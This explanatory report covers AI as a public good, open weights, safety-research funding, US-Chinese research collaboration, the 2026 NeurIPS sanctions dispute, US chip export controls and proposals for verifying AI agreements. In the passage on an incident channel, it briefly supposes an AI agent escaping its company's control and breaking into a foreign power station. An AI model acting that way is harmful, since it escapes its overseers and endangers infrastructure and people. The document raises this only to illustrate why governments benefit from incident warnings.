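DeepMind chose to make AlphaFold open. In February 2026 its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, but kept it for itself and its partners. Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI* quotes the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who called it a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". Gabriele Corso, who co-developed a rival open-source model, doubted that private data had been essential and thought open developers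 could improve a lot with existing data. If he is right, outsiders may eventually produce a public version, but they will have to repeat work Isomorphic has already done.

Incident reports describe accidents and misuse so that other developers can avoid them. Each new report adds to what developers know, but a company may embarrass itself by filing one, and it can learn from others' reports without filing any. A group of developers could discourage this free-riding by sharing reports only with companies that file their own. This would make the reports a club good, but outsiders would not get warnings they might need.

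Computing power most clearly fails both tests. A government can give researchers free time on its machines, but that time is still a private good, like a free school meal, because two groups cannot use the same hour on the same chip.

### Restraint and the lone defector

If restraint prevents an AI disaster that would have harmed every country, no country can be excluded from the benefit, and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. Whether one defector can undo everyone else's restraint depends on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable firm, so safety is a weakest-link good: if either firm races, both are at risk. Safety is closer to a total-effort good in Gan's model, where every laboratory adds to the hazard and one laboratory's restraint helps even if the others keep racing.

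The difference affects how much a partial agreement helps. If danger accumulates, three of the five leading developers can make the world safer by slowing down, even if the others refuse. If the first system past some threshold causes the disaster, a slowdown by the same three may do little more than delay it. Countries without the chips or expertise to build such a system have little effect on the danger in either case.

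A treaty can also discourage defection by denying defectors a benefit other than the public good itself. Nobody can shut a country out of the benefits of the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage it, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied to only 38 rich countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without cutting their emissions. Barrett attributes the treaties' different results to these incentives. Anomaly replies that the treaties also differed in cost, because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals but not for fossil fuels. AI looks more like the climate in this respect, since no cheap substitute exists for a more capable model.

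### Is AI safety a global public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that the label "global public good" might help governments justify joint action and see why markets spend too little on safety. It offers the idea for discussion and lists its problems at length.

Some parts of AI safety fit the definition of a global public good much better than others. A low risk of catastrophe is non-rival and non-excludable, as is published knowledge about how to reduce the risk. The chips, money and specialists needed to produce this knowledge are rival and excludable, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also predicts that safety knowledge will eventually spread even if intellectual property restricts it at first, partly because AI researchers have usually published openly. This prediction is less safe now that the leading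 laboratories have begun to withhold papers.

The paper describes another obstacle, the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding how a model works internally can help people supervise it, but they can also help engineers build a more powerful one. A government may therefore keep a safety discovery from its rivals even though sharing it would make everyone safer. The paper lists some safety work that developers can separate from capability research, including tests for harmful content, plans for responding to incidents and mechanisms for shutting a system down. These are the best candidates for global public goods because a government gives up little by sharing them.

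The label may also blur responsibility. A handful of companies and countries build the most capable models, and the paper warns that a global framing risks weakening their accountability. Few people would ask the towns downstream of a chemical plant that might leak to help pay for its safety valves. The company creates the danger and should pay to contain it. Likewise, precautions for a company's own AI model are mainly a matter for that company and its regulators, though it makes sense for many countries to fund basic safety research that no particular company has a duty to do.

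### Open weights

A developer can deny everyone else access to a model's weights until it releases them. After release, people can copy the weights without leaving less for others, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Released weights are therefore non-rival and non-excludable, which makes them a public good, whether the developer released them out of generosity or to win customers.

A model's weights are a public good, but the machines needed to run it are a private good. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that adapting and deploying an open model takes data and computing power that only a few actors can provide. They want public institutions to supply the missing infrastructure. Without it, a clinic may be free to use a large model but have no machine that can run it.

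Attackers can use the weights too. In economics, "public good" describes who can use something and does not guarantee that everyone benefits. Suppose a release is worth 20 to each of ten countries, but criminals use the model to do 130 of damage in each of two of them. The gains total 200 and the damage 260, so the world loses 60. Samuelson's condition still applies, but some of the benefits in the sum are negative, and the countries that lose cannot opt out.

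A public bad, such as an epidemic, is excludable if people can be protected from it. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* gives the example of polio, which became excludable when scientists developed a vaccine. Software repairs can similarly protect people from some attacks. If repairs halved the damage in the release example, releasing the model would produce a gain of 70. The case for releasing a model is therefore stronger if defenders have had time to prepare, at least for harms that repairs can prevent.

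Users need only one developer to release a good open model, so the benefit to them depends on the best single effort. But keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation depends on the weakest link, because every capable developer has to hold back. Zhipu's release of a model that could hack about as well as Mythos Preview limited what Anthropic's restraint could achieve.

A model that predicts protein shapes and one that writes programs for breaking into hospital computer systems can be equally public once their weights are released. Whether a government should encourage a release depends on what the model can do and who can defend against it, which the two tests for a public good do not measure.

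### Who pays

Governments, companies and charities often share the cost. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, its backers raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other supporters include Canadian and Australian government bodies, Microsoft, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. The first round funded about 60 projects, averaging roughly £450,000 each.

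OpenAI and Anthropic both help fund a research programme whose results either company could use. The programme is cooperative in that sense, but its results become public goods only if the researchers publish them.

Investors put far more into results that a company can keep. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 (AAP, *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*), more than 50 times the size of the Alignment Project. The comparison is rough, because Isomorphic also has to develop drugs and the Alignment Project is only one source of money for safety research. But it fits the theory, since Isomorphic's investors can expect a share of the profits and the Alignment Project's backers cannot.

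### When "global public good" is a slogan

AI as a whole cannot be a public good in the economists' sense, because it includes chips, electricity and engineers' time. People who call all of AI a public good usually mean that it should benefit everyone. This is a reasonable aim, but the phrase can give the impression that AI already does.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China was committed to providing international public goods relating to AI. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) lists what China offers. Its open models, with more than 10 billion downloads, pass both tests once released. The 5,000 training places that Xi promised developing countries over five years do not, because each place can go to only one person. A weather-warning system for 30 countries is closer to a club good, unless other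 countries can use it too. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) goes further, linking the new body to making AI itself "an international public good". The phrase also has competitive uses. *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the speech as both an offer of open AI to developing countries and a criticism of American export controls.

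The United Nations uses a stricter term, "digital public good", for open software, data, content and AI systems that meet nine requirements, including an open licence, respect for privacy, a contribution to development goals and precautions against harm. The official register contained 241 entries at the beginning of 2026, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026) reports that no AI system had yet received formal recognition. Developers often cannot publish their training data or show where it came from, and most harm occurs after release, when they may no longer know who is using the model. The lack of recognised AI systems is awkward for governments that promised in 2024 to develop open AI models "that benefit society as a whole", but it also suggests that the register's standards are meaningful.

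The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to move "towards making AI a global public good". In *China has all but caught up*, he proposes an international research programme modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would share its results with the world, making them public goods. He also suggests a law requiring companies to share their weights, designs and training data with accredited scientists and research organisations. Companies would then share far more than they do now, but a start-up in Lagos without accreditation would still have no right to the models. Under the law alone, the models would therefore still be a club good, though more people could use them.

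## Scientific collaboration across borders

Much public knowledge about AI comes from researchers in different countries who write papers together, build on one another's results, share software and move between laboratories. Each of these activities leaves records that can be counted, but every count is incomplete.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Authors at institutions in two or more countries | Unpublished work, and how much each author contributed |
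| Citations | Whose published work others refer to | Code and ideas that people use without citing a paper |
| Shared tools | Who downloads or improves foreign software and models | Whether the makers and users ever had contact |
| Movement of people | Where researchers studied and where they work now | Partners who stay at home and work together online |

Joint papers are the easiest form of collaboration to count because databases list each author's institution, but databases do not list nationality. *AI entanglements*, a study by MERICS, a German think tank that specialises in China, suggests that many of the Europe-based authors on European-Chinese papers are Chinese nationals studying or doing research there. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student in Manchester and her old professor in Wuhan counts as British-Chinese even if no British scientist worked on it.

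Totals also depend on how a database defines AI. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 joint American-Chinese papers in a decade, based on a Georgetown University database. MERICS cites 64,325 between 2010 and 2021, from another database. According to both sources, no other two countries write as many AI papers together.

*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers many sciences, finds that other countries generally preferred American research partners to Chinese ones before 2010, but that this preference gradually reversed. However, these countries still cite Chinese work less than expected and American work more than expected. Chinese researchers also cite American research far more than American researchers cite Chinese research.

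### What two million papers show

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 to find which countries work together more than their size would suggest. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But France mattered more to Tunisia, because it accounted for almost 15 percent of Tunisia's joint papers and only 5 percent of Italy's.

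For each year, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the world's network of joint papers. In these versions, each country kept roughly its real number of partner countries and joint papers, but chance decided who worked with whom. A tie between two countries counted as significant if their real number of joint papers exceeded the random average by more than two standard deviations, averaged over 2017 to 2021. (A standard deviation measures how much the random results vary.)

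The United States had significant ties with 46 countries in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had such ties with only 17, mostly neighbours or places with strong historical links, such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong. Yet the two countries had a similar number of international papers.

The tie between the United States and China was not significant. They wrote fewer papers together than chance would give, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021, even though the raw number of their joint papers kept rising. An example with two imaginary countries shows how both can be true:

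| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Country A's joint papers with all foreign partners | 100 | 400 |
| Country B's share of the foreign partnerships open to A | 10% | 25% |
| Papers A and B would write together by chance | 10 | 100 |
| Papers they actually write together | 10 | 60 |

The two countries now write six times as many papers together. Their joint output used to match the number expected by chance, but it is now 40 papers below that number. The real calculation is more complicated but uses the same comparison.

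Gallo and colleagues conclude that China and the United States are "holding back" from working together. Politics may not be the whole reason, because most of the largest producers of AI research are drifting apart. Britain, Germany, Italy and France work more than expected with smaller neighbours but not with each other, even though France and Germany are not generally seen as being in an AI race. The tendency of smaller countries to work with larger ones may also explain part of the gap between the United States and China. That gap was growing long before the China Initiative began in 2018.

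France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both the United States and China over the two decades. Australia did too under one version of the method, but not under another. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. A country could move away from a partner and still be close to it. India, for instance, still had a significant tie with the United States.

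MERICS found that the share of British AI papers with a Chinese co-author rose from 11 percent in 2017 to 21 percent in 2021. But Chinese research was growing so fast that chance alone would have produced a large increase. A British university would probably notice its increased reliance on Chinese colleagues, but the comparison with chance shows that other countries' ties with China were growing even faster.

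Gallo and colleagues think the countries in between keep knowledge flowing across the divide and make the two sides less likely to write incompatible rules. They also advise both powers to court these countries to "win" the AI race, which would make scientific collaboration a way of competing.

Their data end in 2021, before the American chip controls and the boom in chatbots. Newer figures are less complete. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that American-Chinese collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also finds that the rate of international collaboration in AI was highest between 2015 and 2019, at about 36 percent, though China and the United States still collaborated more than any other pair of countries.

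*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) reports that China has recently overtaken the United States as the main partner of 14 EU countries for two-country papers in computer science. The United States is still well ahead in medicine and the social sciences.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, a policy in the NeurIPS conference handbook nearly split the field. NeurIPS belongs to a foundation registered in California, which has to obey American sanctions. On 23 March the foundation published its handbook for the December conference. It wrote that the law barred it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represented sanctioned institutions, so it would not accept their papers.

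The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that combines several lists. Americans may not do any business with those on the strictest one, the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), which the Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a commentary for AI practitioners, explains that another list, which includes the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, only stops Americans from trading the listed companies' securities. That restriction doesn't apply to reviewing papers, but anyone who followed the link would have concluded that NeurIPS was banning researchers from Huawei and dozens of other Chinese organisations.

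On Wednesday 25 March the China Computer Federation, an academic society, urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The society would remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences and journals if the conference did not change course, according to Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times. Some researchers elsewhere objected too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that on Thursday Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not referee any NeurIPS papers this year.

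On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, joined the protest. CAST's *Statement* (2026) ended its funding for travel to the conference and said that NeurIPS 2026 papers would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. CAST would still recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated it fairly.

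The conference soon reversed the policy, Baptista of Reuters reported. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, saying it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only SDNs and anyone the conference reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It also wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, an error that makes the miscommunication explanation more plausible.

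The boycott probably sped up the correction, but NeurIPS did not have to defy American law to make it, because the law had never required the part that NeurIPS dropped.

The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its sanctions even after the apology and was asking organisers of Chinese AI conferences how the events could become more competitive. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years said many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

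IJCAI, another large AI conference, gives some reason to doubt that such pressure works. The China Computer Federation had downgraded it, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers than anyone else, according to Leiphone's August review, *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many of them from attending. People from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group also remain on the organising committee for NeurIPS, which meets in Sydney this December. The number of papers there from Chinese institutions will be better evidence of the boycott's effect than what researchers said in April they would do.

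### Who can close a field

No single government controls AI research, but several parties can shut people out of it. The United States has power over NeurIPS because the NeurIPS Foundation is registered there, even when the conference is held in Sydney. If the Treasury added Huawei to its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, the conference's present rule would exclude Huawei researchers without any change to the handbook. Some scientists have therefore suggested moving the foundation abroad.

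Lawyers and administrators can exclude people by being too careful. It is unclear whether peer review counts as a forbidden service, and no court has ruled directly on the question. The American government has twice settled similar disputes in favour of openness. In 2004 the Treasury dropped a rule that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. In 2019 the IEEE, a large engineering society, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then backed down after the Commerce Department clarified a different set of rules. In 2026 the Treasury issued no such clarification, so the corrected policy depends on how the foundation interprets the law.

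China's influence over NeurIPS comes from the papers and reviewers it supplies. In 2025 it overtook the United States in papers presented at the conference, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. NeurIPS also needed more than 20,000 reviewers that year. It can make up for lost submissions by accepting a larger share of the rest, but losing experienced reviewers directly harms the quality of its decisions. Chinese academic bodies can influence both submissions and reviewing by deciding which papers help a researcher's career. They have much less say over the conference's rules, since the NeurIPS foundation's 2025 board had no publicly listed member from a mainland Chinese institution.

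Fear can discourage collaboration even where no rule forbids it. Mengye Ren of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. He has personally seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the United States and China. The publication counts show many such collaborations, but they don't measure how many researchers decided against starting one.

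### The case against joint research

The main objection to scientific collaboration with China is that it may help the Chinese army or police. MERICS examined this risk for Europe using 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022, each with at least one author in China and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. Almost half involved Britain. In 16,386 of the papers, or 44 percent, the Chinese partner belonged to an institution that the military controls or has close ties with.

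That figure is alarming, but it reflects who the partners were rather than what they studied. Many of the papers from military-linked universities were harmless work on medicine or the environment. The figure also misses some research that might be dangerous, because MERICS left Tsinghua University out of its risk assessment even though Tsinghua does important military AI research.

Individual cases are more persuasive. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich co-wrote a paper with colleagues from a Chinese army university on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, a step towards automated targeting. In 2021 a researcher at the University of Huddersfield worked with a Chinese partner to propose a better way to detect "abnormal" behaviour on surveillance video. The partner's university runs joint laboratories with the ministry in charge of the police.

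Collaboration can also help a competitor gradually, over decades. In 1997 France's national computer science institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation founded a joint laboratory called LIAMA, partly to encourage Chinese scientists to publish abroad. At its peak it connected 18 laboratories. The Chinese institute is now a world leader in AI research and has worked extensively with the police. Some of that work was on face and iris recognition that companies later sold for mass surveillance. MERICS does not show that French research went into those products. But LIAMA did strengthen a future competitor, and checking individual papers would not have revealed that.

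MERICS still opposes a general break, partly because it would achieve little. Most European research appears in journals that Chinese scientists can read anyway. Collaborators do learn things that the finished paper leaves out, such as which approaches failed, but both sides now benefit from this. China is a leader in computer vision, one of the most common subjects of collaboration between Europeans and Chinese. China also funds much of the work. About half of the papers named a source of funding, and 80 percent of those had Chinese money.

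Contact also lets each side learn what the other can do and what worries it. Siemens, the German engineering company, opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2019 and studies safe and responsible AI with Chinese partners there, an opportunity it would lose if it left. MERICS adds that isolation might make Chinese AI research more secretive, leaving foreign governments to guess at more of it. The benefit of learning about each other is hard to measure, but it would matter most in a race.

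### Better research or only more citations?

Defenders of collaboration often say that international papers are better, and their usual evidence is that other researchers cite these papers more. MERICS reports that European-Chinese AI papers receive more citations than European ones. Gallo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by AlShebli and colleagues whose title says that China and the United States produce "more impactful" AI research together.

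MERICS calls citations an accepted measure of quality, but a joint paper can attract more of them without being any better. A paper by authors in China might get 12 citations, ten from Chinese colleagues and two from Germans. With a German co-author whose colleagues know her work, the same paper might get six from Germans, which would raise its total by a third with no change in its contents. Good researchers may also find foreign partners more easily, in which case their papers would have done well anyway.

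*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China's share of highly cited AI papers in 2025 was well above its share of all AI papers, while the United States and the EU each had a slightly smaller share of highly cited papers than of all papers. The study cautions against concluding from this that Chinese research is better, because citations also depend on the size of a country's research community and whom its members tend to cite. Researchers in both China and the United States strongly prefer to cite work from their own country, and China has a very large number of researchers.

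Studies that follow the same scientists over time avoid part of this problem. American medical researchers with Chinese partners became less productive after the investigations of foreign links, which suggests that joint work brings a real benefit. Citation counts may exaggerate that benefit, since the drop was larger when they were included. The size of the benefit in AI is still uncertain. A more direct test would be to have experts grade AI papers without seeing the authors' names, or to compare how often other laboratories can reproduce the results.

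### Research security

Research security is the effort to keep foreign states from misusing joint research. MERICS recommends looking at both the partner and the likely use of the research, since neither is enough alone. The same computer vision method can find cancer cells or pick out the facial features of an ethnic group, and a university with military ties may also do valuable work on cancer.

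Security advice can work if it comes early. iFLYTEK, a Chinese company that has developed monitoring tools for the police, approached a European speech-recognition researcher. A mathematician whose algorithms improve target recognition was about to invite a Chinese scientist who had worked on killer drones. Both researchers listened to security advisers, and neither collaboration went ahead.

Formal controls are weaker because EU export rules exempt basic research and, for AI, mostly cover hardware. An export compliance official at one European university told MERICS that the university's scientists routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services, and that most of it was not basic research. MERICS suggests updating the controls, giving universities better information about partners, and considering whether to close some AI subjects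 to students from military and police-linked institutions.

A short, precise list of forbidden partners and uses would also protect collaborations not on it. When the limits are vague, people stay well inside them. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact" to be safe, and that the university now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

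## Agreements and joint institutions between governments

Scientists can work together without much help from their governments, but unlike governments, they cannot promise that an army will show restraint or that a data centre will admit inspectors. Each such promise requires a government to give something up. The table lists six forms of cooperation, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Form | What a government gives up | What it needs to check | Example |
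|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Officials' time | Nothing | The American-Chinese dialogue on AI |
| Warning of incidents | Secrecy about its own failures | Whether a warning is true | The planned American-Chinese incident channel |
| Sharing test methods | Some knowledge of what it can detect | Whether the tests work, which it can find out by running them | The network of AI safety institutes |
| Common rules | Freedom to do what the rules forbid | Whether the others obey | A limit on the size of training runs |
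| Joint research | Money, and sole ownership of the results | How partners use both | CERN, in physics |
| Joint control | The power to decide alone | Almost everything | None yet in AI |

The need for trust generally grows down the table, though the order is not strict. Two governments might share research on crop diseases but refuse to warn each other about an accident in a military laboratory. A government that has only talked can walk away and lose nothing. A government that obeys a rule may fall behind if its rival secretly breaks it, so it needs either confidence in the rival or a good way to check. Under joint control, a partner could leave with a copy of the model's weights, and no later inspection would get them back.

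### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. Specialists differed on how much the visit had achieved. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, described the "uncertain promise" of the new channels, while Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

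Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two agreements on AI. The White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the same two agreements but calls the technology AI throughout. The ministry also reported that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

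The difference over the name is harmless, but neither government has defined what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Governments solved this problem for nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, by adopting a convention that lists what a state must report, including the time, place and likely cause.

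An AI channel would be most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which then breaks into the computers of a Chinese power station. A quick warning could keep Beijing from retaliating, but Washington would have to admit that an American system had caused the damage. If no warning came, Beijing could not tell whether there had been no accident or Washington had kept quiet about one. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

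On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

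Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

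The word "major" matters because some warships can already shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since a sailor could not react in time. A rule about any military decision would forbid this, whereas a rule about major operations would allow it and leave each army to decide what counts as major. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by late November how the agreement would work.

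President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional forces. So far, the two governments have made modest commitments, mostly to talk and to warn each other. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit for creating working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

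### American controls on chips

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods or knowledge abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the United States has expanded its controls on AI chips since October 2022 to limit what Chinese companies can use for frontier models. The controls also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. He reported few Chinese orders for it, because China is trying to build its own chips.

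A Chinese company can get around a ban on buying chips by renting them. The chips might stay in a data centre in Malaysia while engineers in Beijing use them over the internet. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on the 19th, the day he met Xi.

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H200s.

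That limit is strict for anyone training a frontier model. At 40 percent of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, 760 H200s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. The rule also adds together data centres that work as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. But a company that only wants to run a finished model could still do a lot with 760 chips.

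The rule also requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the customer is American, because the US government thinks dealers there are more likely to pass chips on. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their users. Enforcement is still difficult. ABC News also reports that Singapore has investigated Megaspeed, a company based there that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The inquiry concerned possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.

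### How inspectors could check a limit on AI

A shared rule does little for a government that cannot tell whether its rival is obeying it. The 1972 convention against biological weapons did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases and watch missiles being destroyed. The two countries eliminated almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty.

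AI is harder to inspect than missiles, since a dangerous model fits on a few hard drives. Training one is easier to detect because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what large numbers of chips are doing:

1. Inspectors keep track of who owns advanced chips, starting at the factory.
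2. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training run that should have produced those weights.
4. Inspectors repeat small parts of the run and check that the results match the fingerprints.

A developer that hid a large training run would have fingerprints it could not explain. Inspectors could run their checks on computers that both sides trust, which would protect the developer's data and methods.

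The plan relies on knowing where the chips are, but millions of advanced chips are already in use with no record of their location. It also assumes that dangerous models need many chips. If a new method cut the necessary computing power to a tenth, the 760 chips could do in about a year what would otherwise take them ten. A treaty would therefore need a limit that its members could lower quickly.

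The Shenzhen agreement on military AI would be even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. Even an honest army might comply in name only, if an officer had three seconds to approve each target. The agreement could still hold, because neither government wants a machine to start a war without its approval. When each side would have its own reasons to comply, as in a stag hunt, a clear promise does some good even without inspectors.

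### Can chip controls and agreements coexist?

Competition and cooperation have coexisted before. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, while Washington signed arms treaties with Moscow. Bessent takes a similar approach to AI. He wants American laboratories to keep their lead, but told CNBC that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The same officials are responsible for both policies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule.

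In practice, the talks and the chip controls affect each other. The Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, and ABC News reports that Trump suggested the delay may have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Chip controls can also strain the talks. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the latest controls to test the improvement in relations. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

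How well US export controls on chips can coexist with an agreement with China depends on the kind of agreement. Neither government needs the other's chips to send a warning or compare safety tests. A limit on training would be harder to combine with the controls, because China would have to show inspectors where its advanced chips are, and some of them may have been smuggled. The controls therefore give Chinese companies a reason to hide chips that a treaty would require them to reveal. The United States could offer an amnesty for any chips that China declares, or relax the controls as China lets inspectors in. It could then use the controls to bargain, but only if American officials were willing to give some of them up.

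The two governments would also have to agree on what to limit. If each froze its total computing power at today's level, the United States would keep a large lead. If both accepted the same maximum size for a training run, China would give up less than the United States, because it has fewer chips to leave idle. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

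### Organisations open to more countries

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later. Alongside the launch, Xi Jinping offered developing countries training places and open models, so the organisation looks more like a way to spread AI than to limit it. A developing country would give up little by joining. China would gain influence over the standards that members use, so it has a competitive reason to be generous. The United States seems unlikely to join while Washington rejects global governance.

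The United Nations has created two bodies that require even less of governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without recommending policies. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote shows that American opposition to global governance extends even to a panel that cannot make the United States do anything.

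Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China was not among them. Government specialists in the network run the same tests on the same models and compare results. In one exercise, led by Singapore, they tested models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. The institutes need little trust in one another for this work, because each can repeat the others' tests. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

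Countries outside the two powers also cooperate through regional groups. Researchers at Cambridge analysed 714 policy documents from bodies such as the UN, the World Trade Organization and NATO. The MacArthur Foundation, which supported the project, reports that the researchers found broad agreement on how to regulate and use AI. They recommended cooperation in farming, educational technology, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and healthcare.

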